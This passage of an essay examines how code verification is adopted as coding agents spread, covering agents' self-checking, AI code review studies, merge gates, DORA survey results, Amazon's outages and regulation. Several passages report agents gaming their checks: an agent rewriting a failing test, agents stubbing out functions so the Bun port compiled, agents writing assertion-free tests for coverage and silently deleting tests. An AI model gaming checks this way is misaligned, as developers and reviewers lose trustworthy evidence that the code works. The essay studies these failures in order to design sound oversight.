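But if a developer also spends ten minutes checking the specification, the cost rises to about $18, and the proof would have to catch about 90% of those defects to break even. If the company bore the whole loss, 18% would be enough. For code that handles card numbers, where a defect might cost $500,000, the proof would need to catch only about 1%. Cheaper proofs have changed the decision mostly for code where a failure is expensive. For other code, the time spent on the specification matters far more than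 the price of the proof.

Checks that take less effort than a proof can also find some of the same bugs. A property-based test would already find the negative price for SAVE200, leaving fewer bugs for a proof to catch. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* argues that theorem provers are still too rigid to scale economically. It proposes a middle way in which a model writes down its assumptions about the code and a fuzzer looks for inputs that violate them.

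This saves less work than it seems to, because someone still has to decide whether the rules are the right ones. A team that has written and checked a rule for a property-based test has already done most of the work needed for a proof, if a verifier supports its programming language.

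## Agents that check agents' code

A coding agent can run a compiler, a linter or an existing test suite even if the developer never thinks of it, because these checks, unlike proofs and property-based tests, don't need anyone to decide on a rule first. Developers only have to adopt the agent to get the checks, which removes much of the need for effort and discipline that held back earlier practices. However, it also makes the agent that wrote the code its main checker.

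### Inside the agent's loop

Suppose the shop's developer asks an agent to "reject invalid discount codes", meaning codes like SAVE with no number after it. The agent might work like this:

1. It reads `apply_discount` and edits it to return nothing when a code is invalid.
2. It runs the type checker, which reports that the checkout page expects a price and may now get nothing.
3. It changes the checkout page to show a message instead.
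4. It runs the linter, which finds an unused variable, and deletes the variable.
5. It runs the tests, and one fails. The agent treated SAVE200 as invalid, but the test expects that order to be free.
6. It changes either the function or the test, and runs the tests again.

The type checker and the linter would have interrupted a human developer, but the agent deals with both in seconds. The failing test is harder, because the agent has to decide whether the code or the test is wrong. If it rewrites the test, every check passes and the shop stops honoring SAVE200. The old test is useful because somebody wrote it before the agent misread the request. Telling the agent to write a new test first would not help, since it would base that test on the same misreading.

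How an agent checks code depends as much on the project as on the agent. An agent can't run a test suite if the project doesn't have one, so two teams using the same agent may get very different checks.

Products also differ in how often they review their own pull requests. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.83 million pull requests by agents between January 2024 and April 2026. Of those that received an AI review, Copilot reviewed about 96% of its own and Devin 77%. OpenAI's Codex reviewed about half of its own, while other products did nearly all the AI reviews for Cursor and Claude Code. A review by the same product may be part of its normal workflow, whereas a review by a second product usually means that somebody chose to install it.

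Selvanayagam and Ghaleb detected AI reviews on only 8.8% of the agents' pull requests. The true share is higher, because some reviews leave no recognizable signature. The number of pull requests with a detected AI review grew from about 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to about 80,000 in the third.

### What an AI reviewer sees and writes

Some AI reviewers see only the diff, while others also see the request and the rest of the project, and can run the code and write their own tests. On GitHub, the reviewer usually comments on particular lines and may attach replacement code that the developer can apply with one click. CodeRabbit's reviewer labels its comments, for example as a "potential issue", a "refactor suggestion" or a "nitpick". In Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's data, the first AI review typically arrived within five minutes, faster than the warnings from Facebook's Infer.

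### How often developers act on the comments

Companies report fairly high figures for their own AI reviewers. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) cites one from Beko, an appliance maker, and *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) cites one for Google's AutoCommenter. *HalluJudge* (2026) gives one for a reviewer that the software company Atlassian uses internally. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) and *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) provide a comparison from public GitHub projects.

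| Source | Where | What counts as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alenezi | Beko | Somebody resolved the comment | 73.8% |
| *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* | Google | Somebody resolved the comment (estimate) | about 40% |
| *HalluJudge* | Atlassian | A developer who rated the comment gave a thumbs-up | 66% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | 341 Python projects | Somebody marked the thread as resolved | Copilot 72.9%, Cursor 67.2%, Codex 54.8% |
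| *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* | 300 projects | The suggested code entered the project | 16.6% |

The definition of success explains much of the spread. Marking a thread as resolved takes one click and doesn't prove that anybody fixed the problem. Alenezi gives the example of a function that should reject any quantity of zero or less. A developer might fix it for negative numbers, forget zero and close the thread. Counting resolved threads can also understate success. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions in unresolved threads, and in 114 of them the developer had accepted the comment without marking the thread as resolved.

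AI reviewers do worse than people on a stricter measure, whether developers adopt the suggested code. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which developers addressed 60% of human reviewers' comments, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% for AI reviewers, depending on the tool.

Developers had two main reasons for rejecting comments in the discussions that Cynthia and colleagues read. In 112 cases, the code was deliberate and the reviewer did not know the project well enough to see why. A reviewer of the shop's code might likewise object to free orders for SAVE200, unaware that the shop intends them. In another 67 cases, the comment was wrong. Comments with ready-made replacement code were the most likely to succeed, which is consistent with Google's experience of one-click fixes.

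#### A better measure, and its limits

Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *CodeReviewBench*, tried to measure how useful AI code reviews are by what developers did next. For about 500,000 merged pull requests and 18 review tools, an AI model compared each suggestion with the developer's later changes. Human experts who repeated a sample of these comparisons agreed with the model 85.6% of the time. More than half of the pull requests had no human activity after the AI review, so Zhang and colleagues left those out of the scores. A developer who did nothing may have found the comments useless or may never have read them.

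In a separate test, experts judged 150 comments against the full change and found that 60.7% identified real issues. If the rest were false alarms, the false alarm rate was about 39%, which is above the level at which Coverity's customers stopped paying attention and nearly four times Google's limit for warnings during code review. AI reviewers evidently raise many false alarms, even though AI can filter out those from static analysis tools.

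Some of the researchers work for Greptile and Augment, which make AI reviewers, so the study is not fully independent. It does avoid the usual problem with vendors' benchmarks for AI reviewers, which Zhang and colleagues note is that every vendor wins its own.

Vendors also describe a lack of human comments as a success. Chowdhury and colleagues quote Qodo, which sells AI review, as reporting that 80% of pull requests get no human comments when AI review is on. In their own data on agents' pull requests, projects merged 45.2% of those that only AI had reviewed and 68.4% of those that only people had reviewed. Maintainers may ignore a pull request they don't want and leave the AI as its only reviewer, so the difference doesn't show that AI review harms a change, but it does show that a lack of human comments often means a lack of interest.

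### What AI reviewers miss

Field data can't show how many defects a reviewer missed, because nobody knows how many there were. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, used code whose faults they knew. They took 90 agent-written changes to Django, a Python web framework, that had all passed a benchmark's usual tests. Stricter tests and a check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong and 35 correct. Three Claude 5.5 models of different sizes then reviewed each change at low, medium and high effort. The reviewer had the original bug report and the whole project, and could run commands and write tests. It had to accept or reject the change and list its findings.

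| Model | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | At high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 (small) | 78% | 51% |
| Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | 65% | 49% |
| Opus 5.5 (large) | 67% | 45% |

Over all nine settings, the reviewers accepted 59% of the wrong changes and rejected 9% of the correct ones. Even in the best setting, they accepted almost half of the wrong changes. About 17% of the Django changes that pass the benchmark's usual tests fail the stricter ones. At those rates, a team that let the reviewer decide would reduce the share of wrong changes from 17% to about 11%, and about half of the changes it rejected would be correct.

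The reviewers may be better than these figures suggest. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the bug report may not require the behavior that the stricter test checks, so a careful person might have accepted them too. The sample also excluded every mistake that the ordinary tests could catch. Shen and Zhang work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that requires an AI review before each code upload, so the poor results run against their commercial interest.

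On other material, reviewers are more likely to reject correct code than to accept faulty code. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), six AI reviewers accepted only about 1% of faulty benchmark programs but rejected 10.6% of correct ones. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, they rejected 16% of correct programs. Asking for a fix may lead reviewers to report faults that aren't there.

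Repeating the review helps, but with diminishing returns. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an AI reviewer read each program eight times. The reviewer came from a different vendor than the model that wrote the code. Across the eight readings, it flagged 30% of the defective programs and 16% of the correct ones.

Human reviewers also miss many bugs. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of Mozilla, which makes Firefox, in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in changes that the reviewers approved. The figures are not directly comparable, but a team that replaces a hurried human review with an AI one may catch nearly as many bugs, though it would lose the reviewer's knowledge of what the company wants.

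### When the author and the checker make the same mistake

If an agent misreads "SAVE10 takes 10 off" as ten dollars instead of ten percent, it can repeat the mistake in both its tests and its review, so the review adds little evidence that the code is correct.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) explains that once a model has written faulty code, that code becomes part of what the model reads when it writes the tests. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), models wrote tests after seeing a program with a bug. Only about 3% of the tests failed on the faulty program and passed on the corrected one, as a useful test should. Many were written to expect the buggy behavior.

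Suppose 100 code changes each contain a defect, and two reviewers working separately would each miss 40 of them. The more their mistakes overlap, the more defects both will miss.

| Second reviewer's mistakes | Defects it catches among the 40 left | Defects that ship |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first reviewer's | 24 | 16 |
| Partly shared | 8 | 32 |
| Identical | 0 | 40 |

In the middle row, the second reviewer misses 80% of the defects that the first one missed. All three second reviewers would look equally good if tested alone. The middle column determines the cost inequality's `d`, the chance that a check catches a defect when no other check would.

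Even in the partly shared case, a reviewer can save more than it costs. In the earlier example, where 2% of changes contain a defect that would cost $5,000, catching an extra 8% of defects saves the company $8 a change and saves a team that bears a fifth of the loss $1.60. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, a review cost between half a cent and nine cents on average. If one change in ten also raised a false alarm that cost $10 to handle, the total would be just over $1 a change. A mediocre reviewer is therefore worth running, provided that nobody stops doing a better check because of it.

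### Does a different model help?

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested two models as both authors and reviewers on 116 programming problems. The reviewer read the problem and the draft, then wrote the final program without being able to run any code.

| Author | Reviewer | Solved before review | Solved after review | Programs fixed | Programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
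| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Claude's reviews helped GPT-5.5, but when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it broke 13 working ones and fixed three, so a different point of view isn't all that matters in a reviewer. Claude, the stronger author, gained nothing from either reviewer, while GPT-5.5 gained from both. Newer models have replaced these two, but a reviewer probably still needs to be at least as good as the author. A reviewer that only comments would also do less damage than one that rewrites the program.

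*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found more support for mixing models. The study used 30 pieces of work written by Claude, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Only a third of the material was code, and Song could not fully verify the records of Claude's own reviews.

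Reviewing code in a new session helps even when the model stays the same. An earlier experiment in *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared a review in a new session with a second review in the session that had produced the work. On a combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms, the new session scored 28.6% and the original session 21.7%. However, the new session was not significantly better than a single review in the original session.

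Checking code with another vendor's model won't correct a misreading of the request that every model shares. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defense program. The programmers' versions often failed on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues instead had agents from several companies write 48 versions in three programming languages, and ran each on a million inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

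Having three versions vote on each answer still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and about two-thirds of all possible groups of three never failed. Agents can now write three versions of a small program cheaply, but the shop would still give the wrong discount if all three treated "10 off" as ten dollars.

### Where an outside oracle exists

An agent can't convince itself that a wrong answer is right if something outside its control already determines the right one. A large example is the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun's 535,496 lines from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model.

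Bun's tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, and they check what Bun does regardless of the language it is written in. On one operating system, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million comparisons. If an agent misread the old code, tests written before the port began would therefore fail.

Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. They first translated everything, and none of it worked. They then used the compiler's roughly 16,000 errors as a list of jobs. For each group of errors, one Claude wrote a fix, two others reviewed it and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the diff, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught faults that the compiler had accepted, including code that freed memory while another part of the program was still using it.

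Agents sometimes satisfy a check without doing the task, and some of the Claudes got code to compile by replacing the functions that caused errors with empty ones. Sumner told the reviewers to reject these workarounds. The tests would also have exposed many of them, since an empty function rarely returns the right result.

In the first full test run, 972 test files failed, and two days later only 23 still did. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. Willison (2026) later found the names of 563 Rust files inside the Claude Code program, which uses Bun, so the new version now runs on many developers' computers.

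The port introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed, which show what the tests could miss. In one case, a necessary step was inside a debugging check that Rust omits from release builds, so the fault never appeared in debug builds. In another, an agent had left in a temporary value that cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Large real projects reached that limit, but evidently none of the tests did. Sumner's team has since added continuous fuzzing and 11 rounds of AI security review.

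People who rebuild the source code of old video games can have an even stricter oracle. They write code, compile it with the original developers' compiler, and compare the result with the finished game byte by byte. An agent can try thousands of versions of a function without anybody reading them, because only a correct one will match. The comparison can't show whether the code is readable, and matching code reproduces the original game's bugs.

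Most everyday programming gives agents a weaker way to check code, because a new feature, such as a new kind of discount, has no earlier version to match. Agents can therefore check their own work best when they are reproducing existing behavior, and worst when a developer asks for something new in one vague sentence.

### Does checking by default count as adoption?

A team can have a check available, run it, or act on what it finds. Routine checks in an agent's loop reach the last of these levels because the agent reads each error and changes the code, which can fix a bug even if the developer never chose the check. But the developer may not know which checks ran, and the agent can still skip or rewrite a test before handing over the code. The loop becomes standard practice only if the same checks run again where the agent can't alter them and a failure blocks the change.

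AI review is less established. It is widely available and many teams use it, but it is not standard practice. In LeadDev's survey, 47% of respondents' organizations used agents to review agents' code. The share of AI comments that developers acted on ranged from under 1% to almost three-quarters, depending on the tool and the measure. AI review also rarely stops a change. In Chowdhury and colleagues' data, pull requests reviewed only by AI had comments but no approvals or formal requests for changes. Teams have good reason not to let AI reviewers block changes while so many of their objections are wrong.

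## Company rules, deadlines and responsibility

AI reviewers rarely block a change, and a linter or test suite blocks one only if somebody with authority decides that it should. The company may need to decide this because its teams won't. In the invented example from the discussion of costs, a check costs the team $7.50 a change and saves it only $6, so the team skips it, although the check would save the company as a whole $30. If the company makes the check compulsory, the team loses $1.50 a change but the company gains a net $22.50.

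### From habit to requirement

Suppose the online shop now has 40 developers and wants its price test, which checks that no discount pushes a price below zero, to run on every change. Announcing this at a meeting would work for only a week or two.

A central tools team could set up the test once for everybody, so that each developer only has to deal with the results. Google's static analysis spread this way. This fails when the tools team never feels the annoyance it causes, which is why Google's "Not useful" button sends complaints to the owners of each check.

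The company could also turn the test on by default, so that busy developers get the check without having to do anything. But this works only if developers leave it on, and developers at Microsoft complained most often that the wrong checks were on by default.

A merge gate blocks a change until its checks pass, so a developer can no longer ignore a failure. It also makes it easier to resist a manager who wants the change released quickly. Gates usually weaken through exceptions. Somebody has to be able to override them in an emergency, and a team under pressure starts to treat more and more situations as emergencies. Tests that fail at random also weaken gates, because developers learn to rerun them until they pass and stop asking why they failed.

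People can also satisfy a gate without doing what it was for. Many companies require tests to run a minimum share of the code, such as 80% of new lines. This test runs every line of the discount function:

```python
def test_discount():
    apply_discount(2000, "SAVE10")
```

A test that never checks the price would pass even if the function added the discount instead of subtracting it. Bored programmers have always been able to write such tests, but an agent told to reach 80% coverage can write hundreds in a few minutes. Gene Kim, who wrote the foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), also lists silently deleted tests among the problems he has seen with AI. A stricter gate could require a person to review any change that edits or deletes an existing test.

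That person would need a reason to look closely, and a named owner has one. If a particular developer is responsible for the discount code, that developer is the one contacted when customers are charged the wrong price. In the cost inequality, ownership raises `s`, the share of the loss that the decider bears. Ownership doesn't have this effect when the owner is only a name in a file or has too many changes to read.

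Developers also need time to verify code. A manager who requires careful review but plans the month as if agents had halved the work makes contradictory demands, and developers may put the deadline first because it usually has a fixed date. One developer told DORA's researchers that stakeholders now expected more work sooner, which had shortened deadlines. In *Balancing AI tensions*, Baolin and Harvey advise managers not to cut their time estimates until they have closed the gap between a quick prototype and code that is ready for customers.

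Their advice draws on 1,110 written answers from Google's software engineers in the third quarter of 2025. Many engineers reported that the time they saved writing code went into checking it, which Baolin and Harvey call a "verification tax". Some of this checking falls to reviewers, who still have to go through every line of a very large change that an author can produce with little effort. All the answers came from one company, and earlier survey questions may have steered the engineers toward code generation.

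### Why reviewers approve without reading

A merge gate can require a person's approval, but it can't ensure that the person reads the code. To explain what makes reviewers careful or careless, Agarwal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University turned from counting pull requests to studying what developers write about reviewing. They collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, and drew a random sample of 3,100 from the relevant ones written in 2025 and 2026. Language models labeled the claims in each document, and the researchers then built a causal theory by hand. The theory has 26 factors, such as review load and reviewer skill, and 67 links between them.

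Most of the paths run through review depth, meaning how much attention a reviewer gives a change. Agents lower it in several ways:

- More code means more to review. Reviewers skim to keep up, and the load also tires them and makes them less willing to do the job well.
- AI-written code looks polished, and reviewers lower their guard when code looks professional.
- Nobody can explain why the code is the way it is. The reviewer has to guess at the intent before judging whether the code meets it, which is slow and discouraging.

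JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes a related problem for reviewers, who don't know where to look hardest because a language model presents every line with the same apparent confidence. When a colleague wrote the code, the reviewer usually knows how experienced that colleague is and which parts of the program they tend to rush, and can ask about anything odd.

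The theory also includes feedback loops that make shallow review worse over time. Reviewers learn a program by reading changes to it carefully. If they skim this month's changes, they understand the program less well next month and are less likely to spot a mistake even when they try. But reviewers who have seen an agent give different answers to the same request become skeptical and read its code more carefully, which takes longer but catches more mistakes.

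Agarwal and colleagues expect a review policy to make reviews deeper and slower, and they cite a practitioner who says that review improves when a team bans "the AI did it" as an excuse. Whether a policy delays changes depends on what it covers, since a risk-tiered rule reserves people's attention for dangerous changes instead of applying to every change.

The small team in the earlier example used to spend 25 hours a week reviewing 50 changes, and now makes 150 changes a week. If every change needs two half-hour reviews, reviews take 150 hours a week. If only the riskiest fifth need two reviews and automatic checks handle the rest, they take 30. But somebody has to decide which changes are risky, and a one-line change to a setting can do more damage than a thousand lines of new code.

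This theory is a set of untested proposals. It is based on what people say about code review, and people who post about AI are often early adopters, vendors or teams that have recently had problems. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that language models may have written some of the documents and mislabeled others. Other researchers might also have drawn the links differently. The theory is still useful for interpreting other evidence, because it explains how one team can find that agents speed up review while another finds that they turn it into a formality.

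### What DORA found about speed and stability

For more than a decade, DORA, a research program at Google Cloud, has studied how companies deliver software. It surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals worldwide between June 13 and July 21, 2025, and also drew on more than 100 hours of interviews and similar material.

DORA measured AI adoption by asking people how much they relied on AI at work, how much they trusted its output, and how often they turned to it when they had a problem to solve. It then compared people in similar circumstances who differed in adoption, on outcomes that included two measures of software delivery.

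- Throughput combines how often a team releases changes, how long a finished change takes to reach users, and how quickly the team recovers from a failed release.
- Instability combines the share of releases that need immediate repair with the share that are unplanned and follow an incident.

In 2025, people with higher AI adoption reported higher throughput and higher instability. A year earlier, higher adoption was associated with higher instability but slightly lower throughput. Instability is a ratio, so it stays the same if a team's releases and failures both double. The 2025 result therefore suggests that a larger share of releases went wrong.

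DORA found no sign that instability did less harm where AI adoption was higher. Teams with unstable releases still reported worse products and more burnout. DORA was testing some people's argument that failures matter less when AI can fix them quickly.

DORA's main conclusion is that AI is an amplifier, helping well-run organizations and worsening the problems of badly run ones. The benefits were greater at companies with a clear policy on AI and a good internal platform (the shared tools and services that a central team maintains). Kim's foreword describes a trial at Adidas in which teams that could test and release their work independently reported productivity gains of 20% to 30%, while teams that depended on a slow central business system gained little or nothing.

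All of this evidence is correlational. A company in a hurry may both push its developers to use AI and release changes before they are ready, in which case the hurry causes the instability. People who trust AI may also judge their own work more generously, which could help explain why they reported better code along with more failures. DORA's researchers say that their data are observational, but they state flatly in their summary that AI "still increases delivery instability." Google sells AI coding tools, but that would give it a reason to play down this finding.

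The survey is also old for a field that changes this fast, and 61% of respondents said they never used AI as an agent. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) covers a period when agents were more common and uses records of more than 28 million automated build and test runs instead of opinions. It also found that teams were producing more code but that some gained far more than others. CircleCI sells the service that runs those builds, so it benefits commercially from reporting a growing gap between teams.

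DORA's report on the financial return from AI (2026) predicts that most organizations will go through a temporary dip in productivity and a period of instability while they learn to check AI's work and adapt their release process. According to InfoQ (2026), the instability finding comes from the 2025 research. The report's sample calculation assumes that the share of failed releases rises from 5% to 6%, and puts the cost in downtime at $344,000. At those rates, a team that went from 100 releases a month to 200 would go from five failures a month to twelve.

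### Amazon after its outages

Amazon is the best-documented company to tighten its rules, although it disputes much of the reporting. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro had caused two outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS). A senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent fix a problem without stepping in, and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon replied that there had been only one outage, in December 2025, and that it affected a single service in one of 39 regions. According to Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*, the company blamed "user error — specifically misconfigured access controls". The Stack reports that AWS then introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", without saying who counted as a peer.

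Amazon's explanation and the employee's can both be true. An agent can take down a service only if somebody has given it the access to do so, and requiring a second person to approve any use of that access addresses the problem each describes.

In March, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week, including one that locked shoppers out of the checkout for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes conflicting accounts. The Financial Times reported that an internal document named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss it. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, wrote that the company had not fully established safeguards for generative AI and would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical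 parts of the store.

Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool took from an out-of-date internal wiki. The company also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who work with AI, and told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need a senior colleague to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

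NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems. Engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before releasing them. This does not necessarily contradict Amazon's denial, because the rule applied to everyone who changed a critical system, whether or not they used AI. Such a rule is also easier to enforce, since nobody has to establish which lines an agent wrote. Because it was temporary and limited to critical systems, it probably took less work than extra review across the whole company would have.

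Extra review might have caught the bad advice from the wiki if the second engineer knew the page was out of date. Amazon said its systems had allowed one team's error to have a broader impact than it should have, which suggests also limiting how far a mistake can spread. That works even when two reviewers miss the mistake.

Spotify's changes were mostly of this second kind. According to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), the increase in code changes led the company to review its controls on quality and reliability. It changed how it tests software, how it monitors software in use, and its ability to undo a bad release. Unlike a rule requiring a second approval, these measures don't take more of reviewers' time with each additional change.

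### Doing without human review

A few teams have moved away from human review. In February 2026, engineers at StrongDM, which sells access-control software, described a small team whose rule is that people must neither write nor review the code. Agents write the program from a specification and keep working on it until it behaves correctly in a set of scenarios describing what a user is trying to do.

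The team's reason was that human reviewers could not keep up with agents. To stop the agents from writing code that only satisfied the tests, the engineers kept the scenarios outside the code, where the agents could not read them. They also built imitations of the outside services their product connects to, so they could run thousands of trials without using the real ones.

Under this method, people do not read the code, but they still have to decide which scenarios matter. It is also expensive. The team suggested that an engineer who spent less than $1,000 a day on AI was not using the method fully. The description is the team's own and includes no comparison with a similar team that reviews its code, so it shows that the approach is possible but gives little evidence of how many defects reach customers.

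Baolin and Harvey take a milder position. They suggest that companies ask whether the usual review, in which a colleague reads a finished change some hours later, is still the best use of time, and say that faster automated tests may be more worthwhile. They also want AI reviewers to comment while the author is still writing, so that fewer problems reach the human reviewer. This is reasonable advice for a team with thorough tests, but a team with poor tests that drops human review would have little left to catch mistakes.

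### Small firms and volunteers

A large company can afford a tools team because it spreads the cost over many changes. In the invented example, the $20,000 setup comes to $2 a change over 10,000 changes. A five-person firm that makes only 1,000 changes would pay $20 each, or $25.50 with the other costs. It might still adopt the check, which saves $30 a change if the firm bears the whole loss from its own defects. A small firm therefore has a stronger motive to check than a team inside a large company, but the savings exceed the cost by much less.

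Small teams can set up a merge gate as easily as large ones, since GitHub offers them to everybody, but they lack separation between the person who sets the rule and the person who has to follow it. A developer who writes the code, owns it and administers the project can waive any gate, much as open-source maintainers often merge their own work without approval.

A company can tell its developers to review an agent's work before asking a colleague to look at it, but an open-source maintainer has no such authority over outside contributors. A contributor can now produce a plausible change in minutes, and a volunteer may then spend an evening finding out what is wrong with it.

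Open-source projects have responded to AI-generated submissions in different ways. The council of Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned contributions made with AI tools in April 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethics. In early 2026, LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, adopted a rule that allows contributors to use AI but requires them to read and review everything it produces before asking anyone else to. Contributors are also responsible for the result. In January 2026, curl's maintainers stopped paying for reports of security flaws after a flood of worthless AI-written ones.

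A ban on AI-written code is hard to enforce because the code often carries no trace of its origin, and the contributors most likely to obey are the careful ones. LLVM's rule is also hard to enforce, since nobody can see whether a contributor read the code. But a maintainer who suspects that a contributor doesn't understand a change can ask about it and close the pull request if the answer is poor. Without a written rule, the maintainer would have to justify the rejection each time.

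## Law, liability and customers

A company can make its teams check code they would otherwise ship unchecked, but it has less reason to when its customers bear the losses from defects. Laws, lawsuits, buyers and insurers can give it more reason. This pressure is especially strong in aviation.

### Certified aircraft software

Companies that make airliner software have to satisfy a regulator, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration, before the aircraft can carry passengers. Nearly all do so by following DO-178C, a standard from 2011. Engineers first work out the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft. This effect determines the software's level, which sets how many objectives the developers must meet and how thoroughly they must test.

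| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | 71 | Every condition, shown to matter by itself |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set share of the code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

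Suppose the shop's free shipping rule had to meet this standard:

```python
if member and total >= 5000:
    shipping = 0
```

At Level C, one test that reaches the second line is enough. Level B also requires a test in which the customer pays for shipping. Level A requires evidence that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes three tests: a member with a $60 order, a non-member with a $60 order, and a member with a $40 order. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

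Tests that check nothing can easily meet ordinary coverage targets. DO-178C mostly prevents this by requiring every test to come from a written requirement and include an expected result. If the tests never reach a line of code, the developers have to find out whether a test or requirement is missing or the line has no purpose. At Level A, someone other than the author must verify 30 of the 71 objectives.

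Companies rarely publish what all this costs. Consultants, who sell help with certification, estimate that it costs from about a quarter more than ordinary development to more than double. Changes are expensive too, because developers have to work out which requirements and tests each one affects. A team that merges 150 changes a week could not work this way unless agents also produced most of the evidence.

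DO-178C clearly makes companies check their code, but it is harder to establish whether it makes flying safer. The standard targets faults where software doesn't meet its requirements, and investigators have hardly ever traced a fatal airliner crash to one. But nearly every airliner complies, so there is no comparison group, and airliners also have backup systems, trained crews and independent accident investigators.

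The standard does not cover errors in the requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a reading from one faulty sensor. The software did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were wrong. A formal proof likewise does not catch errors in its specification.

DO-178C, the flight software standard, has no special rules for AI-written code, but it does have a rule for tools. Developers can use any tool if they still verify everything it produces. They have to show that a tool is reliable enough only if they want it to replace a verification step. An agent could therefore write flight software under the existing standard, but it could not easily take over the independent reviewer's job.

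### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

Few software makers must show a regulator their test results before they can sell their product. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) puts weaker pressure on a much larger group, the makers of "products with digital elements" sold in the EU, which include apps, computer programs and connected devices such as baby monitors.

The act would not cover the online shop's website, because websites fall outside it unless they support a product. If the shop also offered a shopping app, the act would probably cover the app and any code on the shop's servers that the app needed to work. The act could therefore cover the `apply_discount` function when a customer orders through the app but not when they order through the website. Even where it applies, the act deals with security, so overcharging every customer by two dollars would not break it.

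Under the act, a maker must assess the product's security risks, ship it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and normally provide security updates for at least five years. It must list the main outside components in its software and fix flaws without delay. It must also apply "effective and regular tests and reviews" of the product's security and keep the test reports on file. The act does not name a testing method, and its preamble describes the requirements as "objective-oriented and technology-neutral", so a maker could rely on a scanner, a fuzzer or an outside security firm if the result was effective. The act does not distinguish between code written by a person and code written by an agent.

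Most makers can assess their own products and declare them compliant. Password managers, browsers, operating systems and some other products face stricter procedures, which can include examination by an outside body. Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The reporting duties came first and began on schedule on September 11, 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has to send three reports:

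1. an early warning within 24 hours
2. a fuller notification within 72 hours, including any measures that users can take
3. a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available.

Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the second. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026), a guide from the firm Compass Security, describes the notification as a public report, but under the act makers send it to a national security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A separate rule requires makers to tell the public about flaws after fixing them.

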